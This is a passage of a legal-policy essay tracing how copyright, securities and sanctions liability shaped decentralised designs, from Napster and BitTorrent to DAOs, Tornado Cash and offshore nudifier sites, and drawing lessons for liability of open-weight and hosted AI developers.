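Music and film companies sued all three businesses in October 2001. The original Kazaa company, by then a shell with no relevant assets, did not defend itself, so the American court ruled for the plaintiffs by default, but there was nothing to collect. Sharman Networks, which Miles describes as an Australian company, had bought the business and was still running it. Kazaa avoided paying because the company that lost the case had no money and a different one owned the program, not because of its supernodes.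 But by 2005, according to Giblin's *Physical World Assumptions and Software World Realities* (2012), the people behind Kazaa had been held liable in court for their users' infringement and had effectively left the market.

### Aimster and the two appeals courts

Aimster relied on a different part of the law, the requirement that a company know about infringement to be contributorily liable for it. Its service worked through AOL's instant-messaging service, which let people send files to friends on a contact list. Aimster extended this to all its users, so that anyone could search everyone else's shared files. It also encrypted users' identities and everything they sent, and argued that it lacked the required knowledge because it could not see what people were copying.

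| System | Who held the index | Element of liability it weakened | What the company kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napster | The company | Direct infringement, since it stored no songs | Index, accounts and the power to block users |
| Aimster | No full index; the software searched users' folders through AOL's service | Knowledge, through encryption | A tutorial and a paid list of popular songs |
| Gnutella | Nobody | Knowledge, material contribution and control | Nothing, because no company ran it |
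| FastTrack | Users with fast connections | Knowledge and control | Registration, log-ins and advertising |

Courts in different parts of the country treated these designs differently. In April 2003 Stephen Wilson, a district judge in California, ruled for Grokster and StreamCast on the main claims. Following the Ninth Circuit's Napster decision, he held that a company is liable for contributing to infringement only if it has specific knowledge of the infringement while it is contributing and can do something about it. Grokster and StreamCast received notices of infringement, but by then their software was on users' computers. Wilson found that if both companies had closed and switched off all their computers, users could have kept sharing files with little or no interruption. He accepted that the companies profited from the copying, but he compared them to makers of video recorders and photocopiers,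 and the Ninth Circuit later agreed.

In June 2003 the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, upheld an order that shut Aimster down. Judge Richard Posner treated Aimster's encryption as wilful blindness, which the law counts as knowledge. Aimster could have monitored its users and had apparently chosen encryption mainly to be able to deny knowing what they did. Its tutorial used only copyrighted songs as examples, and for a monthly fee, members could download songs from a Top 40 list with one click. Posner suggested five lawful uses for the system, such as distributing music by new bands, but Aimster had produced no evidence that anyone had used it in any of these ways.

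He went further in his reading of Sony. He thought that even if a product has lawful uses, a court should ask whether the supplier would find it very burdensome to detect and prevent the unlawful ones. A developer who gives up control would then have to explain why keeping it would have been too burdensome, whereas under the Ninth Circuit's approach giving up control is a defence.

The disagreement mattered less for Aimster than for Grokster. Miles notes that Aimster's list of popular songs would probably have counted as knowledge under the Napster decision too, so Aimster might also have lost in California. Grokster won in California because it could not stop its users. In Chicago it would have had to show that a design that gave it more control over them was too expensive. It is unclear how binding this part of Posner's opinion was, because Aimster had already lost for lack of evidence.

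His test also depends heavily on when it is applied. Including a filter or keeping an index may be cheap before a program is released but impossible once millions of copies are in use. Judge Wilson looked at what the companies could do after release. A court that wanted to discourage developers from giving up control would have to look at the design decisions they made before it. The same choice of timing arises with open-weight AI models.

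### Lawyers' advice to programmers

The most direct evidence that liability influenced these designs is a guide for file-sharing developers by von Lohmann. Version 5.0, from January 2006, tells them that copyright law has left them two options: "total control or no control". They can build a system that lets them monitor users thoroughly, and then stop any infringement they hear about, or they can build one that makes monitoring impossible. The guide explains how to do the latter:

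- **Sell a product:** Stand-alone software is safer than a continuing service, because a seller who cannot cut off customers has little control over them.
- **Give up later access:** Developers should avoid remote kill switches, automatic updates and contracts that let them terminate a user's rights.
- **Split up the functions:** Different companies should handle searching, file transfer and other tasks, so that a court can order each of them to police only its own small part.
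- **Publish the source code:** If users can delete a filter and rebuild the program, a developer can credibly say that adding one would achieve nothing. The developer can then make money from safer services around it.

Developers also use automatic updates to repair security holes, so a programmer who followed the advice to avoid them would be less exposed to lawsuits from record companies but less able to protect users.

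Version 5.0 came out after the Supreme Court had decided the Grokster case, so it cannot have shaped the designs in that case. But the advice is older. The first version, *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law after Napster* (2001), dates from the same month as the Ninth Circuit's ruling, and its intended readers included investors who wanted to assess copyright risks. Programmers read it too, and in March 2001 mfreed, in *P2P file sharing*, passed it on to the developers of Free Haven, another file-sharing project. That August Cryogenes, in *Protecting Clients*, told readers of the technology site Slashdot to read another article by the same lawyer, on the legal impact of network design. The advice was fully formed by 2003. In *Peer-to-Peer File Sharing and Copyright Law*, von Lohmann (2003) offered developers a choice between "total control or total anarchy", warned them against automatic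 updates and asked whether they had built "plausible deniability" into their products.

Even the 2001 version was too late for the first releases of Gnutella and FastTrack. It could have influenced later versions and newer programs, but programmers passing it around does not prove that they changed any code because of it. The lawyer who wrote it was not neutral, since he represented StreamCast, one of the defendants, in court. Still, he was publicly telling developers to give up control for legal reasons, which is much stronger evidence that the law shaped the designs than a resemblance between the designs and the rulings.

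Wu explains this behaviour by comparing the programmer to a tax lawyer, who cannot rewrite the law but looks for places where it falls short of its stated aims. People who dislike a law can try to change it or avoid it. Changing it usually takes organised, well-funded lobbying, and music listeners had never had much influence over copyright law. Avoiding it took only a few programmers, and everyone who downloaded their software benefited at once. Wu sees the same pattern in casinos that moved their servers abroad, and in advertisers who turned to email because the rules on unsolicited advertising covered only post and faxes.

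Wu does not expect the method to work against most laws. Copyright was unusually vulnerable for two reasons. First, it had long relied on gatekeepers, such as publishers and record manufacturers, because few other people could copy and distribute works on a large scale. Wu found almost no cases before 1990 of copyright owners taking action against people for copying at home. Once software let ordinary people copy and distribute works widely, owners had to pursue millions of individuals. Second, the public saw little wrong with sharing music. In a 2000 survey, 78% of people who downloaded music did not think they were stealing.

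AI developers may be gatekeepers too, but the public is far less tolerant of the harms that most worry supporters of AI liability, such as cyberattacks, than it was of music sharing. A network of people openly using AI for crime would face hostility from the police and the public that Kazaa's users never faced. File-sharing is therefore a better guide to AI uses that many people regard as harmless, such as imitating an artist's style, than to the most dangerous ones.

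### The inducement rule in Grokster

In June 2005 the Supreme Court reversed the rulings in favour of Grokster and StreamCast. Giblin argues that the companies had avoided existing law so successfully that the Court had to recognise a new theory of liability, inducement, to rule against them, though lawyers dispute how new it was. Under this theory, liability did not depend on whether the companies could control their users, and the Sony ruling's protection for products with lawful uses did not apply.

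The rule requires both an act that encourages infringement and an intention to encourage it. As von Lohmann summarises the opinion, the acts included advertisements aimed at Napster's users, newsletters with links to articles about infringing uses, and replies to customers who were having trouble finding or playing copyrighted material. Internal messages and draft advertisements helped to show what the companies wanted. Three other facts also pointed to intent:

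1. They had tried to attract former Napster users, whom the Court called "a known source of demand for copyright infringement".
2. They had made no effort to develop filters or other ways of reducing infringement.
3. They earned money from advertising, so their revenue rose as people used the software more.

The lack of filters matters most for developers who give up control. The companies' inability to stop infringement had been their best argument in the lower courts, but the Supreme Court treated their failure to build filters as part of the evidence against them. The Court also had plenty of other evidence. A developer with the same software who had advertised only lawful uses and never courted Napster's users would have been much harder to sue, which mattered for later systems such as BitTorrent.

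After the ruling, the EFF revised its legal advice to developers. Between the 2003 and 2006 versions of its guide, it moved the warning against promoting infringement from sixth place to second and removed the section on plausible deniability. The 2006 version also advised developers to be careful with newsletters, customer support and online forums, but still recommended software that left them with no control. The ruling had given developers much more reason to watch what they said than to restore a central server.

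The Court left the lower courts to decide whether Grokster and StreamCast were also liable under the older rules on contributory and vicarious infringement. In separate opinions, six justices split three to three on how far *Sony* protects a product that people use mostly to infringe. The ruling also did not settle whether the older, knowledge-based form of contributory liability had survived alongside inducement, a question the Court took up again in *Cox v. Sony* in 2026.

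Copyright owners argued that a company has the control needed for vicarious liability if it could have redesigned its product to prevent infringement. The law professor Randal Picker has proposed a similar design duty. No court had accepted the copyright owners' argument by January 2006. If one had, removing the server would no longer have been a defence, because the developer could have chosen to keep it.

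## File-sharing after Grokster, 2005 to 2026

Grokster settled within five months of the Supreme Court's ruling. The companies behind BearShare, Kazaa and eDonkey settled during 2006, and BearShare's paid $30 million. A judge ruled against StreamCast that September. LimeWire, the last big holdout, also lost under the inducement rule. BearShare and LimeWire used Gnutella, a network with no index or operator, but each had a company behind it that record labels could sue.

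Copyright owners won every major case against the makers of file-sharing software, but the software survived. Giblin found that the file-sharing category on SourceForge, a website that hosts open-source software, grew 61%, from 2,180 projects in October 2007 to 3,502 in December 2008. The measurement company BigChampagne estimated that 9.35 million people were sharing files at any one moment in 2007.

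Giblin describes this growth as exponential and argues that the Grokster ruling led directly to it. The two project counts don't establish either claim. Both date from after the ruling, and she acknowledges that no reliable earlier figures exist, so the number of projects may have been rising just as fast in 2003. Two counts also can't distinguish exponential growth from steady growth. Listing a project on SourceForge was free, and many of the 3,502 may have been abandoned or never finished. The estimate of users is for a single year. Together the numbers show that people were still writing and using file-sharing software in large numbers two years after the ruling, which is a weaker claim than Giblin's but still a problem for anyone who expected the lawsuits to end file-sharing.

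### Why winning in court did not stop the software

Giblin's explanation starts with machines such as printing presses and video recorders, which cost a lot to develop and manufacture. Their makers needed to earn the money back and kept their designs secret from competitors. So there were few makers, and copyright owners could sue them all. File-sharing software can be developed with little money and no need to earn it back. Two programmers wrote Gnutella in 14 days. In 2004 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten published a working file-sharing program only 15 lines long, and at least one other programmer got it down to six. Some developers on SourceForge had maintained their programs for years with no apparent way of making money from them.

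Many also published their source code, which greatly affected what a lawsuit could achieve. FastTrack's owners kept theirs secret. They could not switch the network off, but an Australian court found that they could have pressured users into upgrading to a version with filters. They settled in 2006 and stopped developing the software, which soon went out of date. Late that year, a German company that measures internet traffic put FastTrack's share of file-sharing in Germany at 0.06%. Without a figure from before the settlement, it is hard to say how much of the decline the settlement caused.

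BitTorrent's inventor, by contrast, published his code, and SourceForge alone hosted more than a hundred compatible programs. A court could have ordered one developer to stop, but the others would have carried on. Giblin thinks this is why, by 2011, nobody had sued the maker of a BitTorrent program over what its users copied.

Her account explains well why lawsuits failed to reduce the supply of software. It explains less well why the ruling would have increased it, because all three conditions already held in 2000, when Gnutella appeared. She suggests that commercial companies left, and that small developers who understood the law and had no business to lose replaced them. This mechanism is plausible, but confirming it would require a count from before 2005.

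The same three conditions apply very unevenly to AI, depending on whether someone is training a frontier model from scratch, copying one whose weights are public, or fine-tuning it (training it a little further to change its behaviour).

| Activity | Is it cheap? | Can people do it without profit? | Do people share it openly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a file-sharing program | Yes | Yes | Often |
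| Training a frontier model | No | Only with a very rich sponsor | Sometimes the weights, less often the data and full code |
| Copying a published model | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the weights are out |
| Fine-tuning a published model | Often, compared with training it | Yes | Often |

A frontier training run takes too much computing power and electricity to repeat at home, and the few organisations that can pay for one are easy to find. A court could not recall weights that a developer had already published, and hobbyists could go on adapting them. But it could stop that developer's next model, and the old one would gradually fall behind, much as FastTrack did. File-sharing is therefore a good guide to what happens after a model's release, but a poor guide to whether strong models would keep appearing if their developers faced ruinous lawsuits.

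### How BitTorrent works

Bram Cohen, an unemployed programmer, developed BitTorrent in 2002 for fans of jam bands, who lawfully trade very large recordings of concerts. It moves a file like this:

1. Someone who has the file uses a BitTorrent program to cut it into small pieces. The program also makes a torrent file, which describes the pieces and how they fit together but contains none of the recording.
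2. That person puts the torrent file on a website. Most BitTorrent programs cannot search, so other people have to find it through the site or a search engine.
3. A downloader's program contacts a tracker, a server that knows who is exchanging this file and which pieces each of them has.
4. The program collects pieces from several people at once and sends them the pieces it already holds. The people exchanging one file form a swarm.

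Programs give priority to users who send data back, which discourages the free-riding that had weakened Gnutella. They also fetch the rarest pieces first, so that a swarm is less likely to lose part of the file. Popular files download faster than unpopular ones because each new downloader also supplies the file to others.

The trackers were the weak point, because downloads that relied on one could stop if it failed for technical or legal reasons. In May 2005 Cohen's official program gained a distributed hash table, which spreads the tracker's job over the users' computers, each storing a small part of the directory. A program looking for a file contacts the computers it has addresses for, and they direct it to others closer to the part of the directory that covers the file, until it reaches one that can list the people in the swarm.

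Magnet links then removed the need for websites to host torrent files. A magnet link holds little more than an identifying number calculated from the torrent's contents. The user's program looks this number up in the distributed hash table, finds people in the swarm and gets the rest of the torrent file's information from them. A website can therefore offer a film by publishing one line of text. The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site that mostly linked to pirated material, turned off its tracker in 2009 because it no longer needed one.

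### Legal avoidance or good engineering?

BitTorrent's design is very well suited to avoiding liability. The company that makes the program need not run the trackers or the websites, and it has no user accounts it could close. Giblin concludes that this design rules out both contributory and vicarious liability as courts then understood them, leaving only inducement. The design also fits von Lohmann's advice to split up a system's functions.

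The timing allows for a legal motive. Cohen wrote BitTorrent after the Napster ruling and could have known what had happened to companies that kept an index, though he can't have been responding to the inducement rule, which came three years later. BitTorrent had no filters limiting sharing to artists who allowed it, unlike FurthurNet, a program launched a year earlier for the same jam-band fans. A later study of 1,000 torrent files classed 89% as definitely infringing and 0.3% as definitely lawful, with pornography making up the rest, though critics disputed its method.

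There is a stronger case that engineering, rather than legal pressure, shaped BitTorrent's design. Wu had argued that a programmer who gave up control to avoid copyright law would have to accept a slower and less reliable network. BitTorrent gave up that control and was faster. Companies with no infringement to hide adopted it. Blizzard used it to distribute World of Warcraft, and Twitter used it to send new code to its own servers, which cut the time from 40 minutes to 12 seconds. Cohen consistently promoted lawful uses and called people who used BitTorrent to infringe "patently stupid", because the system makes them easy to identify. Giving up performance would be a sign of legal pressure, and the original BitTorrent gave up very little.

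The motives for the later changes look more mixed. Removing trackers made downloads more robust to both server failures and court orders. The Pirate Bay said that having no central point was faster and more stable for users, but it said this in the year its operators stood trial. People still needed websites to find links, however, and whoever ran a popular one remained a legal target.

### The raid on kino.to

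Once the commercial software companies were gone and the remaining software makers were hardly worth suing, copyright owners turned to websites and internet providers. Many users had also moved to websites. BitTorrent accounted for an estimated 55% to 75% of global internet traffic by 2007, though the large size of film files inflated that share. But in a 2011 survey of Germans who used unlicensed services for films and television, 80% said they mainly used streaming and file-hosting sites, and only 2% mainly used BitTorrent.

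User liability may have contributed to this move back towards central services. People in a BitTorrent swarm upload while they download and reveal their internet addresses to one another. Somebody watching a stream uploads nothing, and German lawyers disagreed about whether watching was illegal. Streaming was also simpler because films started at once.

*Catch Me if You Can* (Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, 2018) cites the survey and examines what happened when police shut Kino.to, the most popular of these sites. Kino.to organised links to films and television episodes stored on other companies' servers. It earned an estimated €150,000 a month from advertising and received about 79% of visits to German sites of its kind. Police seized it without warning on 8 June 2011, and courts later sent six of its managers to prison for up to four and a half years.

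Aguiar and colleagues had records of every web page that 20,000 people visited during 2011, 5,000 each in Germany, France, Italy and the UK. Almost nobody outside Germany used kino.to, so they used the other three countries to estimate what would have happened in Germany without the raid. They compared the change in German visits to piracy sites with the change elsewhere, which removes the effect of anything common to all four countries, such as summer holidays.

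People who had used kino.to cut their visits to piracy sites by 27%, far less than if they hadn't switched to other sites. Across all the Germans in the sample, visits to piracy sites fell by only 4.5%, and visits to licensed services did not increase overall. Former users who already knew other piracy sites switched to them most readily. Five weeks after the raid, piracy was well on its way to recovering, helped by a new site called kinoX.to. KinoX.to and an older rival each ended up with roughly a third of the market, and 17 smaller sites shared the rest, so another raid would have had to hit several sites to achieve as much.

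The raid also gave piracy some publicity. Germans who had never visited kino.to but read news about its closure increased their visits to piracy sites by about 35%. The effect was strongest for articles that named alternatives or suggested that viewers faced no legal risk. However, the sample included only 100 such people, and those who click on an article about free films may already have been more interested in them.

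These results are good evidence that people moved from one website to another, but not that they moved to decentralised systems, because the study's definition of piracy covered 20 streaming sites in Germany and left out BitTorrent. Anyone who went back to BitTorrent would have appeared to stop pirating. The data also end six months after the raid.

Other measures that Aguiar and colleagues review had modest or temporary effects. New laws in France and Sweden raised music sales by about 25%, but the gain faded after six months. In Britain, court orders that blocked a single piracy site did not send more people to paid streaming, but blocking many sites at once did. Some people still evaded the blocks with virtual private networks.

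### YouTube and licensed streaming

Copyright law did not push every service that hosted other people's material towards giving up control. The 1998 law's protection for data carriers had not covered Napster, but the law also contained a safe harbour for companies that store their users' uploads. Such a company does not owe damages for its users' infringement if it removes material promptly once it learns of the infringement or receives a valid notice from a copyright owner, closes the accounts of repeat infringers, and does not profit directly from infringement it has the power to control. It does not have to search every upload in advance.

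YouTube kept its videos on its own servers and could delete any of them. Viacom, which owned MTV and Paramount, sued it for $1 billion in 2007. The trial judge ruled for YouTube twice under the safe harbour, the second time after an appeals court had sent the case back, and the companies settled in 2014. Meanwhile, YouTube built Content ID, which compares uploads with recordings that copyright owners supply and lets them block a match or take its advertising revenue. File-sharing lawyers had been advising programmers to avoid this kind of control.

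The safe harbour was not the only reason YouTube stayed centralised. Selling advertising on videos is much easier for a company that hosts them, so YouTube had good commercial reasons to keep control. The law only had to ensure that keeping control didn't expose it to ruinous liability. The safe harbour also left copyright owners with a company they could notify and, if it ignored them, sue.

Licensed services also gave users a reason to return to central providers. In *The Decline of Online Piracy*, Quintais and Poort (2019) argue that markets, rather than enforcement, drove infringement down. Aguiar and colleagues cite Dutch figures that support this. Between 2008 and 2012, music piracy in the Netherlands fell from 35% to 23%, while film and television piracy rose from 11% to 18%. Tougher enforcement in general does not obviously explain why the two moved in opposite directions. Survey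 answers pointed to the prices and availability of licensed music and video. Spotify already offered music on demand, but Netflix did not reach Germany until 2014. That delay may also explain why so few kino.to users turned to paid services in 2011.

An American case supports the same conclusion. When some programmes disappeared from Apple's iTunes store, piracy of those programmes rose, while DVD sales did not change. Users wanted convenience, and they stayed with a decentralised network only while it was the easiest source. Hosted AI models are similarly easier to use than models that people must download and run themselves, at least for customers the hosted service is willing to serve.

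### Cox v. Sony

Internet providers were the last large intermediary that copyright owners could pursue over peer-to-peer sharing. The U.S. Supreme Court considered their liability in *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026). Cox supplied internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices, each identifying a connection that someone had used to infringe. Cox sent warnings, suspended service after repeated notices and could close an account after 13. It cut off 32 subscribers for infringement during that time, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about.

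A jury found the internet provider Cox liable for infringing 10,017 works and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the damages but agreed that Cox was contributorily liable, because it had kept supplying customers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in March 2026. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, said a copyright owner must prove intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement through specific acts, as Grokster did, or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Cox had discouraged infringement and internet access plainly has lawful uses, so Cox was not liable merely for knowing about the infringement and doing too little to stop it.

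Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have kept open other forms of liability, including aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from what a defendant knew. Cox would not have been liable even under that approach, because a notice identified only a connection, not the person using it. One connection might serve a family, a university residence or a smaller internet provider with thousands of customers.

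She also objected that the ruling makes the safe harbour for internet providers obsolete, since they no longer need protection from this kind of claim. A provider could now knowingly sell a connection to someone a stricter competitor had cut off for piracy. The majority answered that the safe harbour only creates defences and never made anyone liable. Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, denies that the decision told providers to ignore infringement, but the decision did remove much of their legal reason to act on it. Copyright owners can still sue individual users who share music over BitTorrent, but the Court itself accepted that such suits do little to curb infringement.

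The ruling weakens an old reason for giving up control, which was to avoid knowing about infringement, as Aimster tried to do with encryption. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reads the majority as seemingly rejecting the test based on knowledge and material contribution. If so, an American company with a lawful service can keep logs and read complaints without becoming contributorily liable just for what it learns. The logs would matter more under Sotomayor's approach. A hosted AI provider can often link a request to an account, so it may know much more about an individual infringer than Cox did.

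AI companies soon began using the decision in their own defence. *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal* (Robertson, 2026) reports that by April the Singapore company Nanonoble was relying on it against Disney. In July the image-generator company Midjourney argued that film studios' contributory claim must fail because there was no evidence that it had encouraged users to produce copyrighted material (Mealey's, *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case*, 2026). The law professor Zvi Rosen, who had filed a brief supporting Sony, told MLex that contributory claims were weaker but not dead. *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (Frankfurt Kurnit, 2026) explains that the first rulings to apply the decision, including those in cases about NVIDIA and X, came at an early stage, when judges assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

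None of this changes vicarious liability, on which Napster had also lost. A company with Napster's design would probably still lose today, whatever it knew about its users' infringement. Sony's vicarious claim against Cox failed in the appeals court because Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. An AI company that charges every customer the same monthly fee might try a similar defence, but it would probably fail if a court found that the chance to copy protected characters drew subscribers. The company could reduce that risk by giving up its power to supervise its customers, so it has the same incentive to do so that Napster's successors had in 2001.

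## Blockchain networks and offshore AI services in court, 2016 to 2026

Most of the file-sharing networks taken to court had a company behind them. Blockchain programmers tried to run financial businesses without one, while the operators of some AI services kept a company but registered it abroad. Either arrangement could leave a plaintiff with nobody to sue. In most of the cases that followed, courts and regulators found a defendant but often collected little or nothing.

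### Smart contracts and token votes

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single owner can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain. Anyone can send it money or instructions, and it does whatever its code specifies. Its developers may keep a key that lets them change the program. If they give up the key, nobody can alter the program or take it down.

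People can build an organisation out of such programs. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, hold tokens, which they can trade and use to vote on matters such as fees or software changes. The first well-known one, The DAO, collected about $150 million in 2016 to invest in new projects. That June an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took roughly a third of the money. Most users of Ethereum, the blockchain it ran on, then switched to a version of the record that returned the money to investors. Reversing the theft required a large group of users to act together, and few later victims have had that much help.

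The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American investment regulator, concluded in 2017 that The DAO's tokens were securities, so their sale should have followed registration and disclosure rules. Under a Supreme Court test from 1946, people buy a security when they put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others. The DAO's investors relied on its founders and on the people the founders had picked to vet proposals. In a 2018 speech, William Hinman, a senior SEC official, suggested that a token might stop being a security once its network was "sufficiently decentralized", because buyers would no longer depend on any identifiable group.

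This was one official's view, not a rule, and he didn't say how much decentralisation was enough. It still gave founders a legal reason to disperse control. In 2020 a16z, a large investor in cryptocurrency, published a playbook for "progressive decentralization", in which founders run a project centrally until it has users and then hand it over to them. This resembles von Lohmann's advice to file-sharing programmers, but there was a better legal reason to reward decentralisation here. Disclosure rules exist because insiders know things that investors don't, and a network without insiders has less to disclose. But founders can hand out votes and still make the decisions themselves.

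The CLARITY Act, a bill in Congress, would ease the rules for a token once no person or group controls its network. The House of Representatives passed it in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134, according to Crypto Valley Journal, but it had not become law by April 2026. One sign of control under the bill is holding 20% or more of the tokens, so a founder with 30% would have a reason to sell or give some away.

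### Ooki, Lido and the token holders

The clearest case of founders giving up control for legal reasons is Ooki DAO. Two American programmers owned a company, bZeroX, that ran a service for betting on token prices with borrowed money. In August 2021 they transferred the service to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki. One founder had told users on a call that if regulators asked the founders to comply, they would be unable to, because they would have given everything to the community.

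The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives in the US, sued the DAO in September 2022, and the founders settled for $250,000. A plaintiff must deliver the court papers to the defendant in a way the law accepts, so the CFTC posted them in the help-chat box on Ooki's website and announced them on its online forum. Judge William Orrick accepted this, but he also had the agency deliver them to the founders, as token holders it could identify. Nobody appeared for the DAO, so in June 2023 Orrick entered a default judgment against it. He held that the DAO was an association that the CFTC could sue and fined it $643,542. He also ordered its website shut down, but this could not remove the smart contracts from the blockchain.

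The CFTC counted as members only the token holders who had voted. Summer Mersinger, one of its commissioners, dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from helping to run a DAO. Because token holders could avoid liability by never voting, they had an incentive to give up control, as file-sharing programmers did under control tests.

Private plaintiffs had some success against the same organisation. Users of bZx DAO, as Ooki was then called, lost cryptocurrency in a phishing attack, and some of them sued for negligence. In March 2023 a California court ruled that people holding the DAO's voting tokens could be members of a general partnership, the form that American law gives by default to people who run a business together without setting up a company. The law firm Proskauer describes this as apparently the first ruling on what a DAO is under state law. Each partner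 in a general partnership can owe the whole of an award, so a victim needs to find only one partner rich enough to pay it, even if thousands of others are anonymous.

Lido pools users' ether (Ethereum's currency) to earn rewards, and its investors were rich and easy to find. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens from other investors on the open market and lost money. He sued Lido DAO and several institutional investors for selling unregistered securities, according to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*. Lido did not respond, but an affiliated company, Dolphin CL, appeared on its behalf. According to JD Supra's *The “DAO Jungle” Chronicles*, Dolphin argued that nobody could sue Lido because it was "just autonomous software that runs without human management".

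Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument in November 2024 and let the case proceed against Lido and most of the investors, including a16z. He assumed that Samuels's allegations were true, as judges do at this early stage, so Samuels could still lose. The plaintiffs in the bZx case could too, because the ruling in their case came at the same stage. Neither decision establishes that an ordinary token holder who never votes is a partner.

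The threat of liability alone may change how people organise. A commentary on Eric Goldman's blog, *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes*, points out that anyone who buys a token might take on unlimited liability for what the organisation did before the purchase. It suggests forming a legal entity that shields investors. Wyoming created one for DAOs in 2024, and the members of Uniswap, a large token-governed exchange, voted to adopt it the next year. Partnership law therefore pushes the opposite way from the securities rule, because token holders who want protection have to set up an entity that a victim can name and sue. Any AI project that issues tokens to fund training faces the same choice.

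### Tornado Cash and its developers

Tornado Cash came much closer to having nobody in charge. It is a mixer, a service that makes cryptocurrency hard to trace. Users pay coins into a common pool and later withdraw the same amount to a new address, using a cryptographic proof that they made a deposit, which doesn't reveal which deposit was theirs. In May 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main pools. They had a commercial reason for this as well as any legal one, since people are more willing to deposit money in a program whose authors can't rewrite it to take their money.

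The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, were laundering money through it. A group of users sued. The sanctions law allows the Treasury to block "property" in which foreigners have an interest. In November 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled that smart contracts nobody can change are not property under that law, because nobody can own them or keep others from using them. The Treasury lifted all the Tornado Cash sanctions in March 2025.

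Giving up control thus protected the code but not the people who wrote it. Federal prosecutors in New York had charged one of the founders, Roman Storm, in 2023. They focused on the business around the pools. Storm and his partners ran the website that many people used to access the pools, and stood to profit from Tornado Cash's own token. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions.

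Storm asked Judge Katherine Polk Failla to acquit him, and prosecutors asked to retry him on the two undecided charges. The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid* covers the April 2026 hearing on his request. The request was still pending in August, when Failla moved the retrial to 26 April 2027, as The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports. The existing conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports him.

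That group has told the court that, if the conviction stands, the government could prosecute any developer whose code other people misuse. That claim goes beyond the facts of the case, because Storm also ran a website and hoped to profit from the service. But a general guilty verdict doesn't show which of those facts persuaded the jury, so a programmer who only publishes code can't be sure of being safe.

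Storm argued before the trial that he never controlled users' money, but Failla ruled in 2024 that the licensing offence does not require such control. The version of the CLARITY Act that passed the House would reverse this for many developers by exempting those who do not control users' money from the licensing rules. That exemption would give future developers a stronger reason to design systems they can't control.

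Other mixer cases suggest prosecutors can reach individuals whatever the mixer's design. A Dutch court sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison in 2024. Bitcoin Fog was an ordinary centralised mixer whose operator relied on anonymity. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court upheld Roman Sterlingov's conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

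Prosecutors have advantages that ordinary victims lack, such as search warrants, extradition and years of investigators' time. Courts have at least made it easier for victims to start a lawsuit. *People v Unknown Parties in Ownership and/or Control of Digital Wallet Addresses*, from the New York State courts, describes a New York case over $8 million stolen from a cryptocurrency wallet. The judge let the plaintiff serve the unknown thieves by sending their wallet a token with a link to the court papers. The papers reached whoever controlled the wallet without identifying them. This kind of service is most useful when some of the stolen money is in a currency whose issuer can freeze it.

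### Where the deepfake companies were

Nudifiers turn an ordinary photograph of someone, usually a woman or girl, into a fake nude image. Most are hosted services, so the difficulty for victims is finding the operators and making them obey a court.

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 such websites in August 2024. The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) named ten defendants, linked them to 22 sites and provided for 50 more defendants whose names the city did not know. Chiu described the state of the case to Mantzarlis in February 2026 (*San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 2026).

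| Defendants | Where the complaint placed them | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Briver LLC | New Mexico | Settled |
| One individual | Illinois | Settled |
| Sol Ecom | Florida company with a Los Angeles address | No outcome announced |
| Itai Tech | England | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex and CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | Default judgments expected |
| Three individuals | Estonia and Spain | No outcome announced |
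| One individual | China | Not yet served |

The city had served eight defendants. If the list of defendants had not changed since the complaint, at least five of those eight were abroad, so being foreign did not by itself prevent service. But both settlements came from defendants in the United States. The foreign companies could ignore the case, and three apparently did.

England, Estonia and Spain are also poor places to escape liability, because their own authorities can act. An English court would probably not help San Francisco collect a penalty from Itai Tech, since English law does not enforce fines owed to foreign governments. But the British media regulator, Ofcom, fined the company £50,000 in November 2025 for failing to check its users' ages.

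ClothOff, one of the most popular nudifiers, is a better example of offshore hosting, partly because its ownership is so unclear. The San Francisco complaint alleges, on "information and belief", that the owner is Sol Ecom, the Florida company. In October 2025 a 17-year-old from New Jersey filed a separate suit, saying that a classmate had used ClothOff on a photograph of her at the beach. According to Indicator, a publication about digital deception, her complaint names a different company, AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3, registered in the British Virgin Islands, and a brother and sister in Minsk, Belarus, who allegedly developed and run the service. At least one of the complaints names the wrong owner, or the ownership is more complicated than either describes.

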